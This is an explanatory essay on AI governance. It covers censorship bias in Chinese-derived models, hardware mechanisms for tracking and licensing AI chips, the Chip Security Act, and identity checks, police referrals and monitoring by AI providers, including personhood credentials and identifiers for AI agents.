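A variety of providers would let people who distrust one model use another, and today's models do differ. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found clear differences between regions, and even among US models. But products with different names may be built on the same model. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues) reports that in the first half of 2025, 39% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. The study also tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese narratives. It was qualitative, so it does not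 show how strong the effect is.

Removing the refusals from a Chinese model does not necessarily remove its bias. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that models altered this way still answered questions about Taiwan differently in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in Traditional characters, which Taiwan uses.

A model trained on a censored model's outputs does not always learn to censor. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship when tested with 152 pairs of prompts. CTGT tested only one such pairing and built its model for finance. Naseh and colleagues found that six small models DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs also censored little, at most 0.3% of the test prompts.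 Yet 30 censored answers about Taiwan were enough to teach a model to censor. The most likely explanation is that a new model learns to censor only if its training examples cover the forbidden subjects.

Having a variety of AI models helps people least where censorship is strictest. Users in China, for example, cannot easily switch to a foreign model, and every domestic model offered to the public has to pass the same tests.

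The remaining proposal is public awareness. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that short lessons help people recognise misinformation. Censorship by omission is harder to spot because the answer still reads fluently. People could learn to ask two models from different countries the same important question, or ask it in two languages, and compare the answers. Ball and Hackemann also want researchers to consider how others might misuse their work, but the guidelines of ICML, where their paper appeared, let many authors address this in one standard sentence.

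## Who gains power if AI chips can be monitored or switched off?

Most advanced AI models run on chips from a few companies, so control over those chips could reach many rival models, unlike control over a single chatbot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips interest regulators because they are physical objects with a highly concentrated supply chain, whereas people can copy data and software around the world. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop for specialists in chip security, machine learning and policy. Some of the mechanisms it describes would need new hardware, but others might need only a software update.

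### Where is the chip?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have responded by moving chips through other countries. A location check tests whether a chip is still where its owner says it is:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet.
2. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.
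4. Other servers do the same, and the authority combines the results.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If a chip's answer arrives *t* seconds after the request was sent, the signal has gone out and back in that time, so the chip is at most 300,000 × *t* / 2 km away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a limit of 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km. The chip is usually much closer, because light is slower in glass fibre, cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

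Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in a data centre in Malaysia. The nearest point of the Chinese mainland is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond answer proves that the chip is not on the mainland. A 20-millisecond answer only shows that the chip is within 3,000 km, which includes part of southern China, and a congested network in Malaysia could cause the same delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden place unless the test rules that out. This would stop smugglers from using a slow connection to hide a chip's location, but honest owners with slow connections would also come under suspicion.

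The regulator can estimate a chip's distance more precisely by using typical internet delays instead of the speed of light. However, the owner could then make the chip seem closer than it is by renting a private fibre line that is faster than the usual route. A faster line cannot beat the speed-of-light limit, so the owner would have to copy the chip's secret key to a device in the permitted place or tamper with the servers.

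The authority learns which chip is switched on, when, and roughly where, but not what it is computing. Thousands of people may use one data centre at the same time, so its location reveals little about any of them. Some companies already track their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, citing Reuters, reports that Alphabet does so across its data centres to protect against theft.

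### What is the chip doing?

A location check cannot show whether a laboratory in a permitted country is training a dangerous model. To show that, the chip would have to report its activity. A meter would count the chip's operations or clock cycles, and a protected part of the chip would sign the count so that the authority could check that it came from that chip and that nobody had changed it.

The simplest report would give only the total amount of computing. A former US rule required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A more detailed report would classify the work, for example as training a model or answering users, based on signs such as how steadily the chips run and how they exchange data. The most detailed report could show whether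 the training data included material about building weapons, or whether the company had run certain safety tests.

Even totals can reveal commercial secrets. A competitor could use daily totals to estimate when a company started training a model, whether the work had stalled and when it might finish. A single yes-or-no answer about the 10²⁶ threshold would reveal much less.

A company could also cheat by leaving some of its chips out of the reports. O'Gara and colleagues therefore discuss ways to verify which chips are connected. In one of these, each chip would exchange data only with chips whose identity it had checked, up to a maximum number that a regulator could change. If the regulator lowered the maximum, the chips would cut some of their connections. They would still work, but the owner could no longer combine enough of them to train a large model.

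### What happens when a licence runs out?

A licence gives its issuer the most direct control over a chip. In this scheme, it is a small signed file that permits a chip to do a fixed amount of work:

1. The issuer writes a licence for one particular chip, gives it a serial number and signs it.
2. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is meant for it and rejects any licence it has already used.
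3. A meter counts the work until the chip has used up its allowance.
4. The chip then slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

The issuer can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, without sending a shutdown command. If the licence allows 30 days of work at full speed, the owner can continue for 30 days, or for 60 days at half speed. Smaller licences let the issuer stop a chip sooner, but a short breakdown at the issuer could then stop honest owners from working. Owners could also stockpile licences, unless the chip has a clock that makes them expire.

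| Mechanism | What its controller learns | What its controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Which chip is on, when and roughly where | Nothing directly, unless the chip also locks itself in forbidden places |
| Signed report | How much work the chip did, and possibly what kind | Nothing directly |
| Limit on connected chips | Which owners want to connect more chips | Prevent large training runs |
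| Licence | Who wants how much computing | Slow or stop the chip by not renewing |

A law that protects only privacy would therefore do nothing about the control that licences give.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia

In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, was introduced that May. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a draft avoided any suggestion of a compulsory "kill switch", a function that turns chips off remotely. The draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. It postponed more invasive measures,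 such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study and a review.

These are real limits, but the controls could still expand. The draft's wording would allow features that disable a chip, as long as there is due process. Once chips report their location, the postponed measures would be cheaper to add, just as face recognition is cheaper to add once street cameras are in place in Volokh's example.

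Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, had little enthusiasm for tracking. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* quotes an earlier statement by the company that it "cannot track products after they are sold", although that was about second-hand sales of a different product. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling its AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

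China then accused Nvidia of having too much control over its chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways to access a chip, in the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied building any. In August it published a statement rejecting both backdoors and kill switches, arguing that they would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

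Nvidia nevertheless developed software that can help locate its chips. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

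The Chip Security Act passed its House committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from its sponsor, Huizenga. A supporter quoted by the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the act would deny adversaries computing power and make American chips harder to steal. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

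Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. By November 2026 the draft also let companies replace timing signals with easier options, either inspections of data centres or their own written statements.

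Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He now said he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Senators also asked about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Reliable location checks could have helped to settle whether it was, without relying on either company's word.

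In the same statement, Huang said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, and promised to share information with the US government. He did not say that the information would include data from the tool. Smugglers will not run the tool if it is optional, so lawmakers who want tracking to work have a reason to make it compulsory.

The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that it includes the Act. The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9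 December and then to both chambers for final votes, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

### Chips that stay in place

A location check does not help if a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia and uses it over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this remote use by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These licences are government permits, not files that the chip checks.

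A cloud provider cannot tell whether it needs such a permit unless it knows who its large customers are. A customer registered in Singapore may have a Chinese parent company, and one buyer may split its work across several accounts. The provider therefore has to ask who owns its customers and add up each customer's use across accounts. It would get this information from contracts, payment records and the customers' own answers, because the chip cannot provide it.

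These checks give cloud providers the power to turn customers away. A provider that fears the penalty has a financial reason to refuse some lawful customers, as Indian platforms do with doubtful posts. The rule targets companies that use a lot of computing, so providers have little reason to check the identity of a nurse who uses a chatbot to write a letter.

### Abuse by a government

There appears to be no documented case of a government using a function in an AI chip to spy on its citizens or shut down a laboratory. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that an agency monitoring chips could learn a great deal about companies and the public, and might also control which AI work goes ahead. They cite *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry and colleagues (2024) on the danger of giving regulators too much information and power.

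They also partly answer this concern by pointing out that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add to their surveillance. This answer is a good one for location checks and simple totals, because a count of operations does not show what the nurse wrote, and police who want her letter can order the chatbot's provider to search its records.

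The reply is weaker for detailed reports. O'Gara and colleagues do not know how much of a chip the monitoring component would need access to in order to classify the chip's work. The chip's counters might be enough, or the component might also need the memory holding the data being processed. In a chip that runs a chatbot, that memory can include users' messages, and whoever controlled the component might be able to read them without asking the provider.

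The comparison with existing surveillance also doesn't resolve the worry about control. A government can already close a company, but in a country with independent courts it usually has to give reasons that a judge can review. If the government also issues chip licences, it can delay renewing the licence of a company that criticises it and blame a technical problem. The company would lose its computing power long before a court heard the case.

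O'Gara and colleagues propose limiting monitoring to large systems of the most advanced chips. High-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so this would exclude almost every phone and laptop. But monitoring could still affect many people, because a single data centre can run a chatbot for millions of users. Monitoring might also extend to cheaper hardware, since that may eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

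They also want the law, or even the constitution, to define what officials may see and do. Courts would review decisions, whistleblowers would have protection, and the government would re-examine the rules at least once a year. These safeguards would help most in countries with independent courts, where abuse is already less likely.

Companies have more reason than individuals to fear the reports themselves. A leak could reveal a breakthrough to competitors, and O'Gara and colleagues think that even the fear of leaks could make laboratories work faster and take less care. Governments and armed forces also use AI chips, and have even more sensitive information to protect. Exempting their chips would keep that information safe but leave some dangerous uses of AI unmonitored.

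### Control in the hands of an intruder

An honest agency can still lose control of its system, as telephone companies did in the Athens and Salt Typhoon cases. Intruders could steal commercial secrets from a system that collects chip reports, or stop other people's work by taking over the licensing system.

The issuer's signing key would be an obvious target for theft. A thief could use it to write unlimited licences, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme without directly harming any chip owner. But the thief might also be able to disable chips. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip rejects any licence with a lower serial number than the last one it used. If a thief got a chip to accept a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny usage allowance, the chip would then reject every genuine licence. Engineers could prevent this by making chips accept only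 the next number in the sequence.

An attacker could also cause damage without stealing a key. O'Gara and colleagues mention that attackers could disable the location servers by flooding them with traffic. If the regulator treats every failed check as a sign of smuggling, lawful chips would look smuggled. If chips also lock themselves after a failed check, the attack would shut down the data centre. Using many servers in different places would make the attack harder.

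Protection against tampering could also put the chips themselves at risk. To stop owners from disabling the controls, a chip could erase its keys or destroy itself when it detects an attempt to open it. One proposal is to coat the chip with a thin layer of flammable material. False alarms would be a problem in large data centres. If each of 100,000 chips had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on any day, there would be about a 10% chance each day of at least one false alarm. An intruder who learned to trigger the alarm could destroy the chips, and replacing them would take much longer than restoring a database.

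### One country's leverage over another

Without a remote switch, an exporting country loses most of its leverage over foreign laboratories when the chips arrive. A location check preserves some of that leverage, because the government can find out whether the buyer has kept its promises. A licence would preserve much more, because the government could stop a foreign laboratory's work months or years after the sale.

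The bill's supporters openly connect chips with foreign policy. Huizenga's August 2025 draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, would have had Congress declare that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI, to advance the foreign policy and security goals of the United States and its allies.

Buyers might still be better off with monitored chips than with none. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if the US government could reliably see where chips are and how people use them, it would have less reason to ban sales to whole countries. Countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries could benefit most. The researchers concede that governments would need to be extremely confident in the monitoring before relaxing existing controls. The 2026 defence bill, which contains the Chip Security Act, does not offer China access to chips in return for monitoring. It also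 contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Fear of an off switch can affect buyers even if no switch exists. China's regulator questioned Nvidia while American lawmakers were proposing to track chips, which made its suspicion easier to believe. A foreign government that runs public services on imported chips has to consider what would happen to those services in a dispute with the exporter. It may buy less capable chips made at home, which the exporter could not monitor or switch off.

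Rival countries might still accept monitoring if it applied to both sides. The *Singapore Consensus* says competitors could benefit from working together on certain verification mechanisms. But neither government is likely to accept checks on its chips if the other can change the rules alone.

### Safeguards that exist and safeguards on paper

O'Gara and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these risks. A chip could disclose only the figures a regulator needs, and only with the owner's knowledge and consent. It could also test a company's model to prove that the company had followed a rule. The test would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data confidential while the chip processes it. The regulator would see the result but not the model, and the company would not see the test questions.

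Chips with protected areas are already on sale, and Nvidia's H100 can encrypt data when it works alone. But manufacturers did not design these areas to resist an owner with physical access and plenty of time, and existing ones have weaknesses that could leak information. Proving facts about a training run on thousands of chips is still a research problem.

Another suggestion is to enforce the rules on the chip, so that it cannot do forbidden work and needs to report less. This would protect privacy and secrets better than regular reports would, but it would give more power to whoever writes the rules.

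Publishing a mechanism's design would let chip owners check what it is meant to do. O'Gara and colleagues would publish only this design and keep the rest of the chip secret, to protect the designer's intellectual property. But owners could not tell from the design whether the factory followed it. As chips become more complex, hidden additions become harder to find, so a suspicious government might not accept an open design as proof that a chip has no backdoor.

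James Petrie and others combine several of these ideas in their proposals for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A separate processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce the rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The design would be open, and the rules could change as AI develops. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Petrie, suggest that chips could accept only updates that several international parties had approved. This would prevent one government from turning a location check into a kill switch by itself, but a party with a veto could also block an urgent security repair.

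Companies have already built many of the basic parts needed to monitor and control chips. Chips count their own operations, although owners can reset the counters, and many computers will not start with unauthorised firmware. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. Nvidia has deployed its monitoring software. Government licences for AI chips, adjustable limits on connected chips and shared control of updates are still proposals. Tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips need more research, partly because the chips produce so much heat.

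The safeguards may arrive later than the monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues point out that every delay adds to the stock of chips without any such mechanism, and that hardware changes can take several years to reach production. This makes software that works on existing chips especially attractive to regulators. Such software could fairly soon report a chip's location to its maker or to one government, while an enclosure that several countries trust would take much longer to develop.

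## What is lost if people and AI agents must identify themselves?

Monitoring a chip can show how much work it does, but not which of a chatbot's millions of users typed a particular request. To learn that, a company has to ask its users who they are or read what they write, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did more of each. Suppose the nurse who photographed the hospital kitchen wants to ask a chatbot whether she could lose her job for it. If the provider has checked her passport, her question would be stored with her legal name, so she may decide not to ask.

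### Who has to show an identity document?

OpenAI started with developers, who from April 2025 had to provide identity documents to use its advanced models, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now requires an original government document and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new email address.

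Since January 2026, 新智元 reports, OpenAI has also estimated the ages of ordinary ChatGPT users from how long they have had the account, when they are active, how they use it and what age they gave. Anyone the software takes for a minor gets a restricted version and has to provide a selfie, an identity document or both to lift the restrictions.

Identity checks for security researchers have the clearest justification. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer fixing a product or an attacker looking for a way in. A filter based only on the wording must either frustrate the programmer or help the attacker. If the company knows who is asking, it can relax the filter for people with a legitimate reason. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting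 what models can do to verifying who gets access, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In this case, identifying users is an alternative to censoring them through over-cautious refusals.

A change to Anthropic's privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the identity checks apply to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a wider scope, in which users may also see a request when they open certain features or during "routine platform integrity checks".

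| Who has to identify themselves | What they provide | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who want some OpenAI models | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie or company records | They keep the access they already have |
| ChatGPT users whom software takes for minors | A selfie, ID or both, depending on the region | The restrictions stay |
| Security researchers in OpenAI's programme | ID, information about their device and, since September 2026, a hardware security key | They return to standard access |
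| Some Claude users | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie | They may lose a feature or a way to appeal |
| Security researchers in Anthropic's programme | Personal details and a description of their work | They don't get the programme's extra access |

The security programmes also require more than a name. Anthropic offers individual applicants only the tier for defensive work, and it requires nearly everyone enrolled to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. A researcher who finds flaws in a government's spyware through the programme would have to leave a record of that work with an American company.

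### Who holds the documents?

Both companies use Persona, a firm that specialises in identity checks. For Claude, Persona stores the document and the selfie, and Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who somebody is, doesn't train models on it and shares it with nobody else unless the law requires it. On the same page, Anthropic says Persona may use the data for a modest second purpose, improving its fraud prevention.

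Keeping identity documents with an outside contractor, away from the chats, protects users from a thief who breaks into only one of the two companies. It does little against a court, which can order the provider to hand over both. Contractors also get hacked. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that intruders had reached a contractor's records and might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Many had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age.

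Some people can't pass the check. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch, locked, and would not accept the developer's passport afterwards. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's rule that staff cannot manually override a result. Both companies also refuse digital identity cards, including mobile driving licences.

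Identity records can also give governments a new power. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said it had no choice but to switch the models off for everybody. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

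A provider that had seen every customer's passport could have cut off foreign customers and kept serving Americans. This would have left more people with access, but the order would also have hurt the company much less and angered fewer people, so the government would have had less reason not to issue it or to end it quickly. The documents Anthropic now collects from some users would make a selective ban easier, although the company announced that policy before the order and gave other reasons for it.

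### From a flagged chat to the police

A provider can report a user without having seen a passport, since an email address, a payment card or the chat itself often leads to a name. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation reaches the police:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave, looking for signs of harm.
2. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. They may dismiss it, ban the account or pass it on.
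3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against a set of criteria, with help from mental health experts.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

The policy treats threats of self-harm differently. An earlier version did not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

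OpenAI has already lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police. In June 2025 its software flagged an account, and a reviewer banned the owner but saw no imminent plan that would justify calling the police. The owner later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. Under the new rules it would have reported the account. The case is also a good argument for identity checks, because OpenAI did not find the killer's second account until the killer's name became public.

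Officials are pushing in the same direction. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT after a shooting at Florida State University, and demanded OpenAI's internal rules on threats and on reporting crimes, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). A company in this position risks far more by failing to make a report than by making one it shouldn't have. The purpose of the monitoring is still to prevent violence, but it now catches more people.

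OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say which countries received them, how many led to charges or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The known cases vary a good deal:

- In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. She had saved screenshots of his threats and harassment, so the police did not have to rely on the chats. He pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).
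- In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days over chats about killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.
- In San Francisco, Anthropic reported a man who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He said he was joking, and in early September the police had not arrested him.
- In another Florida case, a woman wrote to Claude at five in the morning that she would shoot up the sheriff's office. She now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, and told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

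The first case is fairly good evidence that referrals can protect somebody. In the others, an outsider can't tell whether the referral stopped an attack or was prompted by a joke or a moment of distress. The record that reaches the police may also be incomplete. In the first Florida case, an officer said the file contained only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian lawyer makes the same complaint. Without the replies, a reader can't tell whether the chatbot was helping to write a thriller or encouraging the user.

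Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting and doesn't say who decides, or what happens to the chats that staff read and decide not to report. Brinsa doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet about either of its cases.

Most of the intrusion probably lies in those unreported chats. Suppose a provider has 300 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence, and its software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Staff would then read about 900 dangerous conversations and about 300,000 harmless ones. If they dismissed 99.9% of the harmless ones and reported every dangerous one, the police would still visit 300 innocent people, a quarter of those reported. The real error rates are secret. OpenAI has promised a report on its safeguards every six months from early 2027, but has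 not committed to publishing its error rates.

Human review can also fail by letting a dangerous user back in. A woman suing OpenAI in California says the company deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a safety team restored it the next day after reviewing chats that named his targets. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault. If her claims are true, more identification would not have helped, because OpenAI already had the information it needed to act.

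### Monitoring users in groups

In *Clio*, which Anthropic published in December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described a less intrusive monitoring system that lets staff study how people use Claude without opening individual chats. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by its topic. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. The system discards groups with too few users, and a final automated check removes descriptions that might still identify somebody. An employee might learn that several thousand people asked for help with complaints about their employer, but would not see the nurse's letter.

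Looking at many chats together can also reveal things that nobody would notice in a single chat. Anthropic used this method to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke the rules.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that someone could misuse a system like Clio for surveillance. They relied on strictly limiting access, collecting and keeping little data, and telling the public what the system does. The operator can drop these safeguards because they aren't built into the grouping method. To stop the spam, Anthropic had to trace a group back to its accounts. An operator who kept that link, lowered the minimum group size and asked for groups of users who criticise a minister would have a list of dissidents without anyone reading their chats. A government that already holds the chats could do the same by running the technique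 itself, which takes only a capable language model.

### Proving that a user is human

Many websites don't need to know a visitor's name. They only need to know that 1,000 accounts belong to 1,000 people and not to one person with a program. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to show this in *Personhood Credentials*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and civil society groups. An issuer, such as a government, checks that somebody is a real person who has not enrolled before, and puts a credential on the person's phone. The credential has to meet two requirements:

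- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential.
- The person appears under a different pseudonym at every website. Websites can't match the pseudonyms, and the issuer can't see where anyone uses the credential, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

If the nurse used such a credential to join a forum for hospital staff, the forum could ban her permanently if she misbehaved, but it could not use the credential to find her account on a dating site. The two sites could still connect her accounts if she gave both the same email address or paid both with the same card. The forum would also see all her posts there under one pseudonym.

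Adler and colleagues themselves listed the dangers. People who lack documents or distrust the issuer could lose access to services that start to require a credential. People might speak less freely if they didn't believe the promise of anonymity. A few issuers and large websites could gain a lot of power over who takes part in online life. People could also steal, sell or lend credentials, or hand them to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, which would weaken the power of any one. But if there are five issuers, a determined person can have five credentials, so the limit becomes less strict.

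World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded and launched as Worldcoin in July 2023, is the best-known attempt to build something similar. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises and calculates a code from the iris pattern. The system compares the code with earlier ones to check that the person has not enrolled before. The resulting credential uses cryptography that hides which person is behind a login, much as Adler and colleagues recommend.

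Regulators have objected mainly to the enrolment. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. Spain's data protection agency temporarily banned the project in March 2024 after complaints that it gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop in May 2024, and South Korea fined it about 1.1 billion won (roughly $830,000) that September. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for scans, because someone who needs the money may not be free to refuse.

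In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered World to give users a proper way to erase their data. World appealed, arguing that its codes are anonymous. It had already begun splitting each code into pieces held by separate parties, so that no single party could read it. The "one per person" rule is hard to reconcile with full erasure, because a system that deletes every record of someone's enrolment cannot refuse them a second credential.

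None of these regulators found that World had tracked what people did with their credentials, so their findings do not refute the claim that people can use such credentials privately. The findings do show that many things can go wrong before anyone uses a credential.

### One identifier for an AI agent

An agent that books a hotel room may make mistakes or work for a fraudster, so the hotel needs somebody to hold responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that show an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an identifier could lead to further information, such as who runs the system and whether it has caused incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) goes further and discusses binding an agent to the legal identity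 of a person or company, as well as ways to undo the agent's actions.

Chan and colleagues worried that logs of agents' activity would be sensitive, because agents will handle much of their users' private business. They also worried that if governments rely on a few large companies to collect the logs, those companies will gain power over users and smaller competitors.

Suppose the nurse's agent has one permanent identifier, and each business checks it with a central registry before dealing with the agent. In one week the agent books a hotel near the health regulator's office, orders medicine from an online pharmacy and emails an employment lawyer. The registry records which businesses checked the identifier and when, but not the booking, the prescription or the email. Someone with those records could still guess that a worker with a health problem is preparing for a dispute with an employer.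 Even if the registry doesn't hold the owner's name, the hotel has it, along with the agent's identifier.

The combination is also rare. Suppose the registry covers a million agents, and that in the same week 10,000 of them book hotels in that town, 5,000 use that pharmacy and 2,000 contact that law firm. If these choices are independent, we would expect 0.1 agents to do all three by chance, so the nurse's agent is almost certainly the only one that did.

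If each service gets a separate identifier, the log contains 17,000 lookups and no number that connects them. Their timing might still connect them, because an agent often carries out its tasks one after another. A week has 2,016 five-minute periods, so if lookups are spread evenly, each period contains about five for the hotels, two or three for the pharmacy and one for the law firm. An operator who suspected the nurse of contacting the lawyer would have only a handful of hotel bookings to check. To guard against this, the agent could spread its tasks over several days, or businesses could check a signed credential without asking the registry.

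| | One identifier | Separate ones that the registry can link | Separate ones that nobody else can link |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the businesses learn by comparing identifiers | They share a customer | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the registry operator learns | The whole pattern | The whole pattern | Three lookups, which timing may connect |
| What the operator can block | Everything at once | Everything, or one service | One service at a time |
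| What happens after a fraud at the pharmacy | Every business can refuse the agent | The registry can warn the others | The agent starts afresh elsewhere |

Separate identifiers therefore protect the nurse from the businesses, but they protect her from the registry only if the registry can't link them. As the last row shows, they also give a dishonest agent a clean record at every new service, which identifiers were supposed to prevent. A hotel may not need to know about a fraud at a pharmacy, but a bank probably would. The company that runs the agent sees all three tasks, including the email, whatever identifiers the agent uses, so they don't protect the nurse from that company.

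Official rules on identifying AI agents are at an early stage. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework that covers how organisations should manage their agents' identities, and NIST's work on the subject is still a proposed project. No government appears to have required people to register their personal agents in a public registry. Companies may make identification necessary before governments do, if banks and shops start turning away agents they can't identify.

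### Does identification change what people say and do?

No study appears to have measured yet whether identity checks or police referrals have changed what people ask chatbots. 新智元 quotes users who said they would rather switch to models that run on their own computers, but they may not follow through. People could plausibly stop using chatbots as a diary, or for questions about their employer or their health. That would be a loss, because somebody with violent thoughts may be better off writing them down and reading a calm reply than keeping them private.

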